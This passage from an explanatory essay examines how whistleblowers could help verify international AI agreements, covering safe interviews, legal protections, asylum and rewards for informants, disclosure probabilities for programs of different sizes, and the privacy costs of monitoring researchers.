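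Staff who know nothing about a violation may still provide evidence of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests showing employees the parts of their employer's official declarations that concern their own work. An engineer might notice that a declared training run used different code from what she wrote. She could then see that the declaration was false, even if compartmentalization kept her from knowing why. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, suppliers, maintenance workers and finance staff, few of whom would be AI researchers.

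An interview is useful only if the interviewee feels safe. The draft agreement would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but a researcher is unlikely to accuse her own government of anything with one of its officials in the room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors have secured, and that all visits last the same time so that nobody can identify a whistleblower by the length of hers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also calls for interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety.

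Scher includes polygraphs as an extra layer, reasoning that even an unreliable signal might prompt further investigation. This seems a poor use of inspectors' time, given how many loyal employees the American weapons laboratories would have had to investigate on that basis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

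### Who would protect a whistleblower?

Vanunu had no official body he could safely report to. The draft agreement notes that nuclear safeguards still contain no explicit protection for an informant whose own government retaliates. The agreement would forbid retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and restrictions on movement, and cancel any contract term that prevented someone from reporting a violation. These protections would also cover relatives and close associates. Other countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help leaving the country.

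Including families matters because a government can pressure relatives who stay behind. There are precedents in American law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise.

Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when inspectors can confirm the report independently. Governments may object that such payments amount to buying defectors.

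These measures aim to raise p. If they quadrupled it from 0.0005 to 0.002, the chance that at least one of 200 insiders would disclose something over three years would rise from 26 to 70 per cent. Nobody has shown that asylum or rewards would have an effect that large on people in a secret state program.

National laws would have to support the agreement. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, June 2025) found that the United States had no federal law specifically protecting AI staff who reported dangers. Existing protections mostly covered illegal acts or fraud against investors, and building a dangerous AI system was usually neither. An agreement that made some research illegal would close part of this gap.

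Wilson and colleagues favour national security exceptions to whistleblower protections, to reassure people who worry about leaks. Depending on the wording, such an exception could leave staff in a secret government program unprotected, although they are the people inspectors would most need to hear from. Legal protection can also be slow. One investigation into alleged retaliation against a whistleblower at Boeing took nearly four years.

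Even a credible report might not lead to an inspection. The draft agreement gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but only after the agreement's Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would still know about the report and could respond with sanctions or its own intelligence agencies. No country has ever used the similar right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand an inspection at short notice.

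### Where these checks are weakest

Exit controls weaken interviews as well as offers of asylum. A researcher who can't travel can meet inspectors only in her own country, where her government controls much of what happens before and after the conversation. The draft agreement would forbid a government to restrict someone's movements as punishment for reporting a violation, but it does not clearly forbid a general travel restriction that applied to her before she reported anything. If she needed her government's permission to leave, asking for it might identify her as the whistleblower.

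Small teams would also make a secret program harder to detect. Public credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. At p = 0.0005, a secret program with 529 insiders would have a 55 per cent chance of a disclosure over three years. One with 50 would have a 7 per cent chance, and quadrupling p would raise that only to 26 per cent. Outsiders would also have fewer absences from the field to notice. AI agents could make small teams more practical, although the people who built and ran the data centre would still know something about the program.

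Careful vetting further reduces the chance of a leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates all its personnel-based methods as having unclear effectiveness, which depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. It treats these methods as additions to checks on chips, and they can also help catch people who tamper with those checks.

Monitoring thousands of researchers would also intrude on many who had done nothing wrong. In the example above, inspectors would have to ask 985 innocent people why they had left public life, and some of the answers would be medical or personal. Scher's list includes secured workplaces where staff can't use their own phones, and monitoring software on work devices. These measures would subject people doing legal work to some of the controls of a secret program. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression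 or to suppress legitimate research.

Inspectors can limit the intrusion by agreeing on a narrow list of questions in advance and by using software that reports only possible violations. They could also monitor fewer people, at the risk of missing someone important. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. But AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than people, and inspectors can't encourage them to cooperate by offering their families asylum, as they could with human researchers.
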